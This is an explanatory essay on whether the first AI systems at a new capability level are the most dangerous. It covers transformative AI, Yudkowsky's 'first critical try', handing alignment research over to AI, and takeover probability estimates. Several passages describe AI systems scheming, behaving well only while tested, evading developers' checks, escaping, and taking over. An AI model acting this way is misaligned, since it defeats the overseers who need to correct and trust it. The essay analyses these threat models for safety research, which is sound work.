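# Lack of operational experience with the first AI systems of a new capability level

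## What operational experience is and what a first system lacks

Operational experience is knowledge gained by running a kind of system in real use, such as airlines have of jet engines and power companies have of reactors. Nobody can have it for a system that does not exist yet, and an argument in the study of AI risk is based on this fact. When an AI system can do things that no earlier system could, its developers start it up with no record of how such systems fail and no safety measures tested on one. By this argument, the first systems at a new level of ability would be the most dangerous. The argument matters most for AI that could change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, because a mistake with such AI might be permanent.

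### The parts of operational experience

The nuclear industry is a useful example of operational experience because it collects this knowledge deliberately. *Operating experience*, from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, defines the term as gathering and sharing what people learn from running nuclear facilities, often including accounts of events and near misses and of how staff found and resolved them, so that the same thing does not happen again. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety guide *Operating Experience Feedback for Nuclear Installations* (2018), staff report events, screen them for importance, investigate the serious ones, watch for trends, make corrections, and check that the corrections worked. An "event" is anything the operator did not intend whose actual or possible consequences for safety are more than negligible, so near misses count.

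A routine like this produces three things. A deployment history records how long and under what conditions people have run the system, and how often it has failed. A failure catalogue lists the ways that kind of system has gone wrong, with causes and fixes. Tested safety practice consists of the measures that operators have tried on the system and found to work.

Passenger lifts illustrate what each is useful for. Suppose a firm has looked after 200 lifts of one model for ten years, or 2,000 lift-years, and has logged 100 cases of a car stuck between floors. The manager can use that deployment history to predict about one such stoppage per lift every twenty years. To find out why a particular lift is stuck, a mechanic needs the firm's failure catalogue instead, which lists what to check, starting with dust on the door sensor, then worn brake linings, then a relay that sticks in cold weather.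 To get the passengers out, the firm needs a drill that works, in which a technician eases the brake open and lets the counterweight move the car to the next floor.

Now the firm installs its first lift that climbs the shaft on linear motors, with no rope or counterweight. This design has no deployment history, so nobody can estimate how often stoppages will occur. Part of the catalogue still applies, since the doors still collect dust, but it has no entry for the motors. The rescue drill is now dangerous because it relies on a counterweight. Without one, a technician who opened the brake out of habit could drop the car.

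Mature industries have long operating records to learn from. The NEA's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Operating Experience (OPEX)* (2025) put the world's nuclear record at more than 18,000 reactor-years. Countries sent 246 event reports to the shared international system in 2015–2017, according to PreventionWeb's *Nuclear power plant operating experience*, and analysts sorted the lessons under human performance, equipment, and management and oversight. By 2006 the NEA's experts had noticed that almost all the significant events in recent reports had happened before in some form. Engineers usually knew the remedy, but it did not always reach the people running the plant, as the NEA's *Regulatory Challenges in Using Nuclear Operating Experience* explains. The operators of a first system have a different problem, because there are no earlier events for them to learn from.

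A deployment history requires more than hours of running. Ferrell and Ferrell (2002), in *Software Service History Handbook*, a guide for the US aviation regulator, start from the standard for airborne software, which defines it as an unbroken period in which the software runs in a known environment while someone records its failures. Anyone who wants credit for such a record must also address questions such as whether the software changed during that period, whether the reporting caught the failures, and whether the old environment resembles the new one. Ferrell and Ferrell remark that the idea looks simple but has proved extremely problematic in practice. A committee writing guidance for ground-based air traffic systems could not agree on how long a record should be. An AI model that its developer keeps retraining and its customers keep putting to new tasks would raise all of these questions.

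### Regimes, jumps and two thresholds

A capability regime is a range of abilities within which systems fail in similar ways and similar safety practices work. A capability jump is a move from one regime to the next, and a new system counts as a first system here only if it makes such a jump. The ropeless lift did, but a lift with a slightly stronger motor does not, because it fails in the old ways and the old drill still works.

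OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes something close to a jump in AI. The company had built a model that could work unattended for very long periods, but many existing safety controls for AI assistants judged one action at a time. Over a long run, actions that each look acceptable can lead to a result nobody would have approved. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that their tests had not captured.

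Two levels of ability have names of their own. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, since renamed, put the term "transformative AI" into circulation. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. A second and more detailed definition has three alternatives, any of which is enough:

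- AI that could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition;
- AI that could do the tasks behind most full-time jobs in the world, or behind more than half of all wages, at about the cost of employing people;
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

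Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, charted six measures of human wellbeing and power across recorded history. They changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars. People who talk about a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean a much smaller change than that.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The usual source is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 1997 wording, quoted in a reference entry by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala, used "the best human brains" as the measure. Transformative AI is a wider category. Karnofsky points out that a system could be transformative without being superintelligent if it sped up science enormously but was poor at much else. The two can therefore arrive at different times, so it makes sense to ask which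 arrival is more dangerous.

People disagree about where one capability regime ends and the next begins, partly because of how the terms are defined. *Transformative* describes an effect on the world, while a capability regime depends on how systems fail, and the two may not coincide. Under Karnofsky's second alternative, a fall in price could suddenly make a system transformative without changing what it can do or how it fails. The effect itself is also hard to define. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares earlier definitions and finds it far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to cause change comparable to the industrial revolution. Regimes may also have no sharp boundaries. In a 2023 statement of its plans, OpenAI described the first artificial general intelligence (AI generally smarter than humans) as just a point on a continuum. If that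 is true of failures as well as abilities, "the first system of a new regime" may refer to a series of gradually less familiar models rather than to a single system.

### Distribution shift and irretrievable failure

Tests are the obvious substitute for operational experience, but they are limited by distribution shift, a term from statistics and machine learning for a difference between the conditions in which people train or test a system and those in which they use it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence (ASI) for about two decades, gives an example from space flight in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines over eleven months of weightlessness,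 and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could spin a probe in a centrifuge or put it in a vacuum chamber, but it could not reproduce eleven months in space on Earth. OpenAI concedes that the conditions in which it tests its own products never perfectly match those in which people use them.

A shift of this kind is an ordinary nuisance when the engineer can try again. If a toaster has a design flaw, the manufacturer can fix it in the next model. A failure is irretrievable when no second attempt is possible, and a plan for repairs does not always remove this danger, because the failure can disable the means of repair. Engineers designed the Viking 1 lander to receive software updates from Earth. In November 1982 they sent one to protect its ageing battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so no further update could reach the lander.

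A failure can be irretrievable for its victims but still leave others able to learn from it. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, in which the bomb's designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout seriously irradiated more than a thousand people and killed some, though the number of deaths is disputed. The designers could still correct their figures afterwards. The argument about AI centres on failures after which nobody could correct anything, because AI systems would have killed humanity or permanently taken control from it.

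An action can be reasonably safe even if its failure would be irreversible. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, gives the example of sipping from a new bottle of water. If the water were poisoned, the drinker could not learn from the mistake, but people drink anyway because poison is so unlikely. An argument based on irreversible failure therefore needs separate reasons to think that failure is reasonably likely, and the lack of operational experience is supposed to provide them.

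### The argument in numbered form

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. New abilities bring new kinds of failure.
2. Developers design tests around the kinds of failure they already know, so the tests can miss the new ones.
3. Nobody has practised the responses that the new failures call for.
4. Some failures of very capable AI would be irretrievable.
5. Therefore the risk is highest at the first use of a system with the new abilities.

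Premises 1 to 3 describe the lift firm on the day it installs the ropeless model. They also fit OpenAI's report that it had to pause access to its long-running model, turn the failures it had seen into new tests, and build a monitor that follows a whole run of actions. This is decent evidence, though it comes from one company and one kind of ability. It gives little support to premise 4, because the staff noticed the problems in time and put the model back into use.

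The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that experience with earlier systems does not carry over well enough. People sometimes get complicated things right the first time. Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example, and attributes such successes to practice in lower-stakes settings that resembled the real one closely enough. Both sides can accept that people can learn something about stronger AI systems from weaker ones, but they disagree about how much and whether it is enough.

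Whether risk is "highest" at first use depends on whether one counts risk per task or total failures. If *p* is the chance that a single task goes badly wrong and *n* is the number of tasks, the expected number of failures is *p* × *n*. Premises 1 to 3 are about *p*, which should fall as the failure catalogue fills up. But *n* tends to rise. Suppose a new model fails once in 1,000 tasks and its developer tries it on 1,000, so about one failure is expected. After a year of fixes, the model is a hundred times more reliable, but customers give it ten million tasks a month, so about a hundred failures are expected each month. The risk was highest at first use per task, but far from highest in total. The comparison changes if a failure is irretrievable, because it can happen only once and there is no later period in which *p* improves.

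Even the fall in *p* depends on operators acting on what they learn. The abstract of *Regulatory Challenges in Using Nuclear Operating Experience* attributes much of the decline in the frequency and severity of warning events at reactors to operators who used past lessons to refit safety systems and retrain staff. Similar events recurred where lessons were recorded but not applied.

There are three positions on whether the conclusion applies to the first transformative systems and whether it applies again at each later capability jump, up to superintelligence. One is that the first transformative systems are the most dangerous, because the builders of every later system will have a record to consult and perhaps trustworthy AI to help them. Yudkowsky holds that the decisive first time comes with superintelligence, on the "first critical try", when people first run a system that could cause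 an irretrievable failure if its design is wrong. OpenAI's stated position in 2023 was that experience builds up from one model to the next, so a developer who releases successively stronger systems and learns from each (iterative deployment) will seldom have only one chance to get it right.

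## The case that the first transformative systems are the most dangerous

On this view, danger peaks when people first run transformative AI and falls afterwards. Every new kind of system starts without a track record, so that alone can't explain why the first transformative systems would be more dangerous than later ones. The argument depends mostly on later builders having help that the first builders would lack, above all a large workforce of trustworthy AI.

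### Building without a record

A January 2026 essay uses the history of steam power to show how easily a capable designer can miss something. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and later inventors made it practical. In 1769, after four years of work, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot produced a steam-powered vehicle without brakes. Earlier steam machines hadn't needed them, since pumps stay in place. By one account, Cugnot drove the vehicle into a wall. The essay asks the reader to imagine designing the vehicle in 1765, knowing all about pumps, if a mistake would be fatal.

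The essay is a reply to Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. A chart by the researcher Chris Olah shows a range of views on how hard this will be for superintelligence, with the steam engine as one of the easier levels. Hubinger argues that if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect, the problem is no harder than the steam-engine level. They could still fail, which would be "particularly embarrassing", but Hubinger does not expect them to.

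The essay describes two ways a developer could fail to align the first system of a new capability level. In one, the developer successfully aligns a model that is almost powerful enough to be deadly, then scales up to superintelligence. The old techniques stop working. Small changes would fix them, but the tests don't catch the problem, and the new model escapes before anyone can make those changes. In the other, the developer knows what to do but skips it to beat a competitor.

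Cugnot's missing brakes illustrate well how a new ability creates a new need, but they are not evidence that overlooking that need would be fatal, which the essay simply assumes. Its first scenario also fits awkwardly with the idea that danger peaks with the first transformative systems. The model that kills everyone is the successor to one that the developer had aligned, so the developer had experience from the earlier model to build on, and it did not help.

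Unlike Cugnot, AI developers also cannot safely test the behaviour that matters most. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can watch an AI where misbehaviour would do limited harm, but they need to know how it will act where it could really seize control. The only direct test is to give it that opportunity. People need no such test to trust that a good friend won't commit murder, but developers know much less about an AI than people know about their friends. They often cannot judge its work or follow its internal processing, and it may be behaving well only to mislead them.

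Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that problems "seem particularly likely to occur" as AI systems pass from less powerful than humans to more powerful, because the range of things they could do, including deceiving people, expands radically at that point (quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*). This is a reason to expect risk to rise at the threshold, but showing that risk peaks there would also require a separate reason to expect it to fall afterward.

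### How a handover would work

The usual reason is that the first systems could help to make the next ones safe. In *Alignment MVP* (2022), Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, suggested that a complete solution to alignment might be beyond human researchers. He proposed the smaller goal of building an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. MVP stands for "minimal viable product", the simplest version of a product that does its job. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, gave the same task to the first safe systems of an imaginary company called Magma, and thought that AI might eventually do much of the work of aligning its successors. The idea is now common. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* lists OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic among the developers whose safety plans centre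 on automated alignment research.

Step by step, the argument goes like this.

1. Humans build AI systems that can do safety research about as well as the best human experts, and that are not much more capable than that.
2. They satisfy themselves that these systems are trustworthy, even on work that nobody can fully check.
3. The trusted systems take over most of the research on making their successors safe. This is the handover.
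4. Each generation does the same for the next, with more skill and a longer record to draw on.
5. Humans therefore have to make an unfamiliar kind of system safe by their own efforts only once.

Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that aligning an expert-level AI researcher is no harder than aligning a superintelligence, because people who could do the second could also do the first. They might also be able to align the researcher but need its help to align a superintelligence. Leike adds practical reasons why this first step may be within reach. Judging an idea is often easier than having one, so people could ask a model for a thousand proposals and keep the best. The model would not need access to the open internet, and it would not have to reveal everything it knew, as long as some of what it offered was useful.

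The fullest account of later rounds is *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It proposes that there is a "Basin of Good Deference", a range of starting points from which an AI is aligned, wise and competent enough to build successors that are more so. The first system would have to start within this range, but it would not have to be perfect. Given such a start and a small or moderate lead, such as one month, over outside dangers like rival projects, Redwood Research puts the chance that the AIs manage the remaining risks at perhaps over 90%.

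These workers could get a lot done in a month because they would be fast. Redwood Research suggests that AIs about as capable as top experts might run more than thirty times as fast as humans. At that speed, each copy would do two and a half years of thinking in a month, and a developer could run many copies at once. The gain is smaller for research that has to wait for experiments to finish.

Besides research, later builders might inherit a world that earlier AIs have made safer. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, alignment researcher Paul Christiano says that aligned AIs could give convincing demonstrations of the danger and take up resources and opportunities that a misaligned AI would otherwise use to grow. In *Success without dignity* (2023), Karnofsky imagines aligned AIs greatly outnumbering misaligned ones, and perhaps becoming so good at finding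 and patching security holes that people could contain even extremely capable systems. A comment on *The problem* argues that if AIs roughly as good as humans exist for several years before wildly superhuman ones, the superhuman ones will arrive in a world quite unlike the present one.

### What its defenders actually claim

Karnofsky, Christiano and Carlsmith all argue that getting the first transformative systems right would make later ones considerably easier to get right. None of them makes the stronger claim that the first systems are uniquely dangerous.

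Carlsmith argues most explicitly that after a developer has safely given an AI its first real opportunity to take control, later moves into new kinds of dangerous situation are "tries" of their own, with no more room for mistakes than the first. But he also thinks that success the first time is meaningful evidence that the approach works, and that it can provide powerful AI labour for the next attempt. Christiano accepts Yudkowsky's claim that alignment has to be right on the first critical try, but rejects his further claim that nobody can learn anything useful from experiments and failures before it. Karnofsky separates the "initial alignment problem" of reaching safe, roughly human-level AI from the problems that come after it. *Success without dignity* recommends being "optimistic by default" once such AI is widespread, though it concedes that humanity would not be "totally out of the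 woods".

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a plan for catching and correcting misalignment in early human-level systems, makes a similar argument. It says that if the first models that can do alignment research on their own are well aligned, "our work gets much easier past that point". If they are not, it says, developers at best lose the use of their best tools, and at worst trust those tools and fail to notice the sabotage.

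In 2023, Christiano guessed that there was a 15% chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans build, and a further 7% chance that those systems would behave but build smarter ones, with a takeover following later. The later takeover can happen only in the 85% of cases in which humanity gets through the first stage, so the chance within those cases is 7/85, or about 8%, roughly half the initial risk. Christiano warned readers to treat the figures as having half a significant digit, and the first stage might include many different systems. Still, the figures show that someone can consistently believe that the risk falls after the first stage but does not disappear.

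The same calculation works on Redwood Research's estimate. Let *g* be the chance that developers achieve a good enough start, and round the later success rate to 90%. The chance of failing at the start is 1 − *g*, and the chance of starting well but failing later is 0.1 × *g*. Failure at the start is the larger risk whenever *g* is below about 91%. If *g* were 50%, the start would account for 50 of the 55 percentage points of total risk. The handover argument therefore implies that most of the danger comes early, unless one is very confident about the start. This conclusion relies on the 90% figure, which is a guess about an operation no one has performed.

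### The handover has no record either

Nobody has operational experience of a handover, so the argument only moves the difficult first attempt to the day when people decide that an AI is fit to take over the work. Redwood Research acknowledges that a bad first handover could lead directly to catastrophe, and that doing it in a rush "poses huge risks". It also says it is unclear how the basin works, how easily developers could get into it, and whether it is real, though the author is fairly confident that something like it is. The account mostly sets aside, for separate treatment, the possibility of scheming, in which an AI pretends to be trustworthy while working towards power for itself. The author estimates that avoiding scheming is a large part of the difficulty, so the 90% figure applies to the easier part of the problem.

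Judging whether an AI does good safety research is hard even if the AI is honest. Carlsmith compares three kinds of research. Some aims to raise a single number, such as a model's score on a test, and anyone can see whether the number went up. Ordinary science is harder to judge, but it has a fairly good record of settling disputes through experiments and proofs. People have little way to check conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, except by thinking it over, and they never agree about much of it. Alignment research includes both of the harder kinds. Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental part first, then using it to improve the methods for checking the rest. This order seems sensible, and it means a developer could hand over some tasks to AI long before others.

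A reader replying to *Can we safely automate alignment research* doubts that this is enough. Research that makes AI more capable is ultimately judged by measures such as revenue, and people who get it wrong can recover and try again. Alignment research depends on human judgement, which may be faulty, and some failures would allow no second attempt. If so, capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard developers try.

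### How errors pass from one system to the next

A failure at the handover would be worse than an ordinary failure because the faulty system shapes its successors. Whether faults grow or shrink from one generation to the next depends on how many of them each system corrects. Suppose a system has *F* faults, each of which leads to an average of *r* faults in its successor, and building the successor adds *d* new ones. The successor then has *rF* + *d* faults. Starting from ten faults, with *r* = 0.5 and *d* = 1, the next generations have 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, and the number eventually settles at 2. With *r* = 1.1, they have 12, 14.2 and about 16.6, and the number keeps rising. The number of faults settles, and the basin therefore exists, only if *r* is less than one.

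For honest mistakes, *r* would plausibly be below one. A system that writes sloppy code can still find bugs in other code, as people can. But a system may not notice some of its own faults, and it will pass those on in full. A scheming system would deliberately pass on its disloyalty and hide it from the people checking. The handover argument is therefore much stronger against incompetence than against deception, which is the fault people are least likely to discover before they hand over.

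Repeated testing offers limited protection. Under Anthropic's plan, developers run many independent checks on a model, and if one flags a problem, they change the training and try again. Anthropic acknowledges that each repetition slightly favours models that evade the checks over models that are sound. With many good checks, a developer might repeat the cycle thousands of times without much harm, but with only two or three, a handful of repetitions could be enough to let a dangerous model through.

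Human checking could also get worse after a handover because people stop practising. A comment on *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that people can judge difficult work because they have done similar work themselves. If AIs take over the hardest decisions, their human reviewers may still sound competent long after they have lost the skill. This is harder to notice when the AIs perform well, because no failures expose it. The deployment history would then grow while the people interpreting it understood it less. Carlsmith points out that AI can do alignment research at an expert level without making human reviewers obsolete, so a developer could keep people involved and accept slower progress.

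### Whether later systems really are safer

Risk falls only if the help available grows faster than the difficulty of making AI safe, and both would be growing. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes two feedback loops. In the first, AI helps build more capable AI. In the second, safe AI helps people make more capable AI safe, measure its risks, and hold back when necessary. The second loop has to keep ahead of the first or slow it down. Leike raised the same problem in 2022, writing that a system good enough to speed up alignment research may be very close in design to one that speeds up AI progress even more, since much of the daily work is the same.

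Redwood Research treats the extra effort as a tax. If making the next generation more capable takes 100 units of research, keeping it trustworthy might take anywhere from almost none to 1,000. The first systems would easily make their successors safe at the low end, but at the high end even perfectly loyal AIs would run out of time unless they could persuade governments and rivals to slow down. Redwood expects the tax to become small eventually but does not claim to know how large it would be until then.

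Karnofsky accepts that only months might separate roughly human-level AI from something far beyond it, and asks whether progress in those months would come mainly from a larger number of AIs or from more capable ones. A rapid increase in the number of human-level systems would present fewer new alignment problems than a rapid increase in ability, because experience with a familiar system still applies to more copies of it but may not apply to more capable systems.

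More capable systems are also harder to make safe. Anthropic expects both main assumptions of its plan to start failing once AI is substantially superhuman at reasoning. Existing methods would be less likely to produce an aligned model, and a misaligned one could find ways past the checks that no human tester had thought of. Anthropic hopes that early AI systems will be able to do much of the safety research by then. Carlsmith notes that the more capable an AI is, the fewer situations are safe to test it in. A superintelligence good enough at manipulating people might be dangerous even to talk to at length. The builders of later systems would therefore have more operational experience and trusted AI assistants to draw on, but would be less able to experiment on the new system itself.

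The best way to reduce the early danger may be to hand over to fairly modest systems. Redwood Research recommends AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, because weaker ones are less likely to scheme and are easier for people to supervise. This makes the first handover safer, but it leaves the AIs to manage a larger increase in capability on the way to superintelligence, which would postpone some of the early danger.

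Other people expect most of the danger to come later. A comment on *Humanity vs AGI will never look like humanity vs AGI* says that most of its writer's disaster scenarios take place long after the first transition, when AIs have a secure place in law and society and can push the world in directions that people dislike. *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* illustrates the forecast in its title with a game in which a player stranded on an alien planet has to build heavy industry to get home, and the pollution harms the local creatures even though the player isn't targeting them. Danger of this kind grows with the scale of AI activity and doesn't depend on unfamiliarity with a new system, so it could keep growing even if every individual system had an excellent safety record.

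## The case that the decisive first time comes with superintelligence

Yudkowsky instead places the decisive first time at the moment people first run AI that could kill everyone on Earth. He argues that if that AI has the wrong goals, nobody will survive to correct them, however well earlier systems behaved. He called this moment the "first critical try" in a long list of reasons to expect disaster, published in June 2022. He and Nate Soares made the case again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Yudkowsky restated it in *Irretrievability* on 4 May 2026, partly out of frustration that people kept misunderstanding it.

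### What makes a try critical

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that extinction is always irreversible, so calling AI a "one-shot" extinction risk adds nothing. Another answered that a try is critical if it is likely to prevent any further tries. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, people could launch a mission to deflect it and, if that failed, launch a better one if they still had time. If they relied on a shield close to Earth, they would learn whether it worked only when the asteroid arrived. By this definition, switching on a superintelligence is a critical try because it could stop people from ever building another.

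The threshold is a level of danger, and AI might cross it before it beats the best humans at nearly everything. Yudkowsky's examples in 2022 included an AI that could get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacked. Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, looks for the first point at which AIs have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that they could disempower humanity if they tried, alone or together. Yudkowsky mostly writes about superintelligence because he thinks anything vastly smarter than humanity would obviously be past this point. A merely transformative system might not be. If it sped up medical research enormously but had no means of overpowering anyone, its developers could make mistakes and try again.

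The argument then goes like this.

1. Researchers can safely experiment only on AI that couldn't kill everyone if the experiment went wrong.
2. Everything they learn from experiments about keeping AI safe therefore comes from AI of that kind.
3. One day somebody runs AI that could kill everyone, and the same methods have to work on it.
4. This AI differs from the earlier kind in ways that matter. For one thing, it has a real opportunity to take over and can recognise it.
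5. If the methods fail, nobody gets to improve them.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the two periods Before and After. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that one cautious developer would achieve little by staying in Before, because within about two years of the leading developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others could do it too.

Many people reply that AI will improve gradually, so there will be no sudden shift from one period to the other. Yudkowsky answers that gradual change helps only if people have time to learn from each step. When Germany invaded France in 1940, its battalions crossed the border one after another, but France still could not study the first, work out how war had changed and rebuild its defences before the next arrived.

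The 2022 list also gives a reason to expect gaps in what researchers learn from weaker AI. Some problems, such as an AI deliberately behaving well to mislead its developers, appear only once an AI is capable enough. Yudkowsky supposes, for want of better information, that about half the problems of superintelligence would appear only after AI had begun to deceive the people studying it. Researchers could try to provoke these later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to guess what all the dangerous ones were, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still worked on much more capable AI. The difficulty would remain even if only one fatal problem appeared late.

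### Three failures that nobody could undo

*Irretrievability* illustrates the argument with two space probes and a line of forts. The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years before a faulty software update cut off contact. Engineers worked out where its antenna might be pointing and tried to regain contact, but failed. The lander could accept updates as a precaution, so that engineers could fix faults remotely, but this depended on a working radio link.

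Yudkowsky compares such precautions to the wings of an aircraft, which hold it up but don't make it weightless, so it falls if they fail. He says the same of the proposal to build several superintelligences and have them keep one another in check. He thinks the proposal would fail, but argues that even if it were a good plan, people would have only one chance to find out, because its failure would kill the people who might have tried another.

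NASA had many advantages with the Mars Observer, the $813 million probe probably lost to a leaking valve. It had flown earlier probes and could test equipment in conditions meant to resemble space. Its engineers knew the relevant physics almost exactly, the machinery was fairly simple, and they had spent years planning for this one mission. Yudkowsky says the probe would have failed much sooner without these advantages, but they weren't enough to save it.

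More data from the same tests would not have closed the gap. If a valve never leaks in 1,000 month-long vacuum-chamber tests, engineers have good evidence about how it behaves in a month in a vacuum chamber but much weaker evidence about eleven months of weightlessness, and another 1,000 tests would barely strengthen that weaker evidence. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers are in a worse position than NASA was, because they understand what happens inside their systems far less than NASA understood space. He compares them to medieval alchemists, who had plenty of recipes that worked but could not explain why.

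The Maginot Line shows how experience can mislead. From 1929 France built a chain of forts, with underground railways and air conditioning, that would have served it well in the First World War. The line left gaps, including one at the Ardennes forest. In Yudkowsky's account, French commanders thought an army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the forest, which would give them time to bring up troops. In 1940 the Germans got through faster, protected by their air force, and France fell. The French had learned real lessons from the last war, but those lessons also made them confident about things that were no longer true.

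This example supports the argument less clearly than the other two, because France had some warning. Yudkowsky mentions that its commanders ignored war games showing that Germany might attack through the Ardennes. They might have avoided defeat by making better use of the evidence they had, so the defeat doesn't show that preparation was bound to fail. A reader similarly argued that engineers or generals could have prevented each of the three disasters by paying more attention to one thing, such as the valve or the update. But they did not know in advance which thing that would be.

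### Ten dollars and a billion dollars

An intelligent system, unlike a valve, might behave differently because an engineer is watching it. Yudkowsky compares this to choosing someone to look after a billion dollars. Lending the person ten dollars to see whether they return it is a poor test, even though it is the same person both times. A clever thief would return the ten dollars to keep the chance of stealing the billion.

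Suppose 100 people apply for the job. Eighty are honest, fifteen would steal any amount, and five would steal a billion dollars but are too patient to steal ten. An employer who picks at random has a 20% chance of choosing a thief. If she first lends everyone ten dollars, the fifteen impatient thieves will keep it and she can rule them out. Five of the remaining 85 candidates are thieves, so her risk falls to about 6%. Repeating the test won't lower the risk any further, because everyone who is left will always return the ten dollars.

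The comparison fits AI well if the AI can tell a test from a real opportunity. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts about AI, gives an engineering version in a comment on the essay. In his example, a spacecraft's software contains a variable that is set to 1 in every test and to 0 only when astronauts are aboard. The variable affects many other calculations, and nobody can read the code. The engineers would learn little about the first flight with a crew, however many tests succeeded.

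Kokotajlo adds that an AI's goals might change even if it never planned to deceive anyone. Once many copies are running a research programme and arguing with each other about strategy and philosophy, they may come across ideas that none of them met in testing, and change their minds about what to pursue. The billion-dollar comparison doesn't cover this case, which is more like a car that runs perfectly for a day in the workshop and then has to survive ten years of dust and snow.

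Better tests might narrow the gap. Researchers could try to read an AI's internal processing directly, or give it a simulated chance to take over that it could not distinguish from a real one. The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quoted in a comment on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, says this could work if researchers had a good enough theory of how the AI thinks. But they would have developed that theory by studying weaker systems, and the AI's internal workings may change a great deal as it becomes superintelligent.

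An alignment researcher in the same discussion thinks the deception is unlikely to last that long. The supplement compares testing an AI to making a colleague called Bob the pretend dictator of a town before making him the real dictator of a country. The researcher says that in practice there would be many generations of Bobs, doing an intern's work at first and later managing teams. Each would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. The researcher expects people to see increasingly large failures along the way, and says that if things still ended badly, it would be because people "had many shots and missed them all".

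I find this argument persuasive for the impatient thieves. As another commenter suggests, an AI might even attempt a takeover with only a 10% chance of success if it expected stronger AIs to replace it soon. People who caught such an attempt would learn a lot from it.

The reply is weaker against patient AIs, because an AI that waits for a better opportunity produces no failures to learn from. Retraining AIs that fail also differs from rejecting dishonest applicants, because some of the retrained AIs may learn to be patient instead of honest.

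### What the argument does not claim

Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker AI. In 2022 he wrote that people could gather all sorts of information from systems too weak to kill them, and in 2026 he said that the Mars Observer would have done worse without the experience of earlier missions. He also denies ever saying that safety must come from pure theory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, used to publish mathematical papers. He complains that people took them as attempts to prove an AI safe, which he says mathematics cannot do even in principle.

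One reader thinks this last denial goes too far. The reader would like developers to treat the critical core of a superintelligence as cryptographers treat a protocol, proving it secure under stated assumptions and then working hard to make sure the real system meets them. Such a proof would still depend on observations of the physical world, so the disagreement is mostly about how much mathematics could contribute.

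The argument also still works if a takeover would take time and some mistakes with a superintelligence are survivable. A large project can allow only one attempt even if its parts allow many. For example, a company may have time to redesign its shoes repeatedly but only enough money to launch once.

Yudkowsky thinks that aligning a superintelligence is possible. He wrote in 2022 that people could probably do it within a hundred years if they had unlimited attempts, and within six months if they had a textbook from the future containing the simple methods that turn out to work. But he concludes that nobody should attempt it with anything like today's methods. In *Irretrievability* he imagines asking an aerospace engineer to build a highly contagious virus that makes people immortal. A good engineer would refuse, because careful testing can make a design work only if the design is already sound.

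### Whether his critics misread him

In 2022, Christiano accused Yudkowsky of sliding between the claim that there is a first critical try and the claim that earlier failures teach nothing. Christiano accepts only the first claim. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, commented at the time that talk of a first critical try plays down trial and error on systems that are not yet dangerous.

Yudkowsky regards replies like these as misrepresentation, and *Irretrievability* is very rude about people who make them. In the comments on the essay, Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, gave the remarks by Christiano and Marks as examples. Another commenter explained the complaint by analogy with a painter who asks whether she will sell enough pictures to cover the rent. Telling her that she is overlooking how selling pictures brings in money would not answer her question, because she already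 knows that it does and is asking whether it will bring in enough.

Another reader checked the 2022 list and judged Christiano's version a mild exaggeration, or "25% strawman", and Marks's a fair summary. That seems about right. Nearly everything Yudkowsky wrote there about applying lessons from weak AI to dangerous AI was discouraging, though he did not write that people could learn nothing. Carlsmith avoids the confusion by treating the question of whether people must succeed on the first critical try separately from the question of whether they can learn enough beforehand.

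Some readers suspected that *Irretrievability* defends an easier claim than the one Yudkowsky believes. The essay argues that a problem with only one attempt can be extremely hard. Yudkowsky believes that disaster is close to certain on the present course, and he relies on other arguments for that, such as the claim that training an AI to behave well does not reliably give it the goals its developers intended. A person could accept everything in the essay about Mars probes and still think the chance of disaster is 10%.

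### How much carries over

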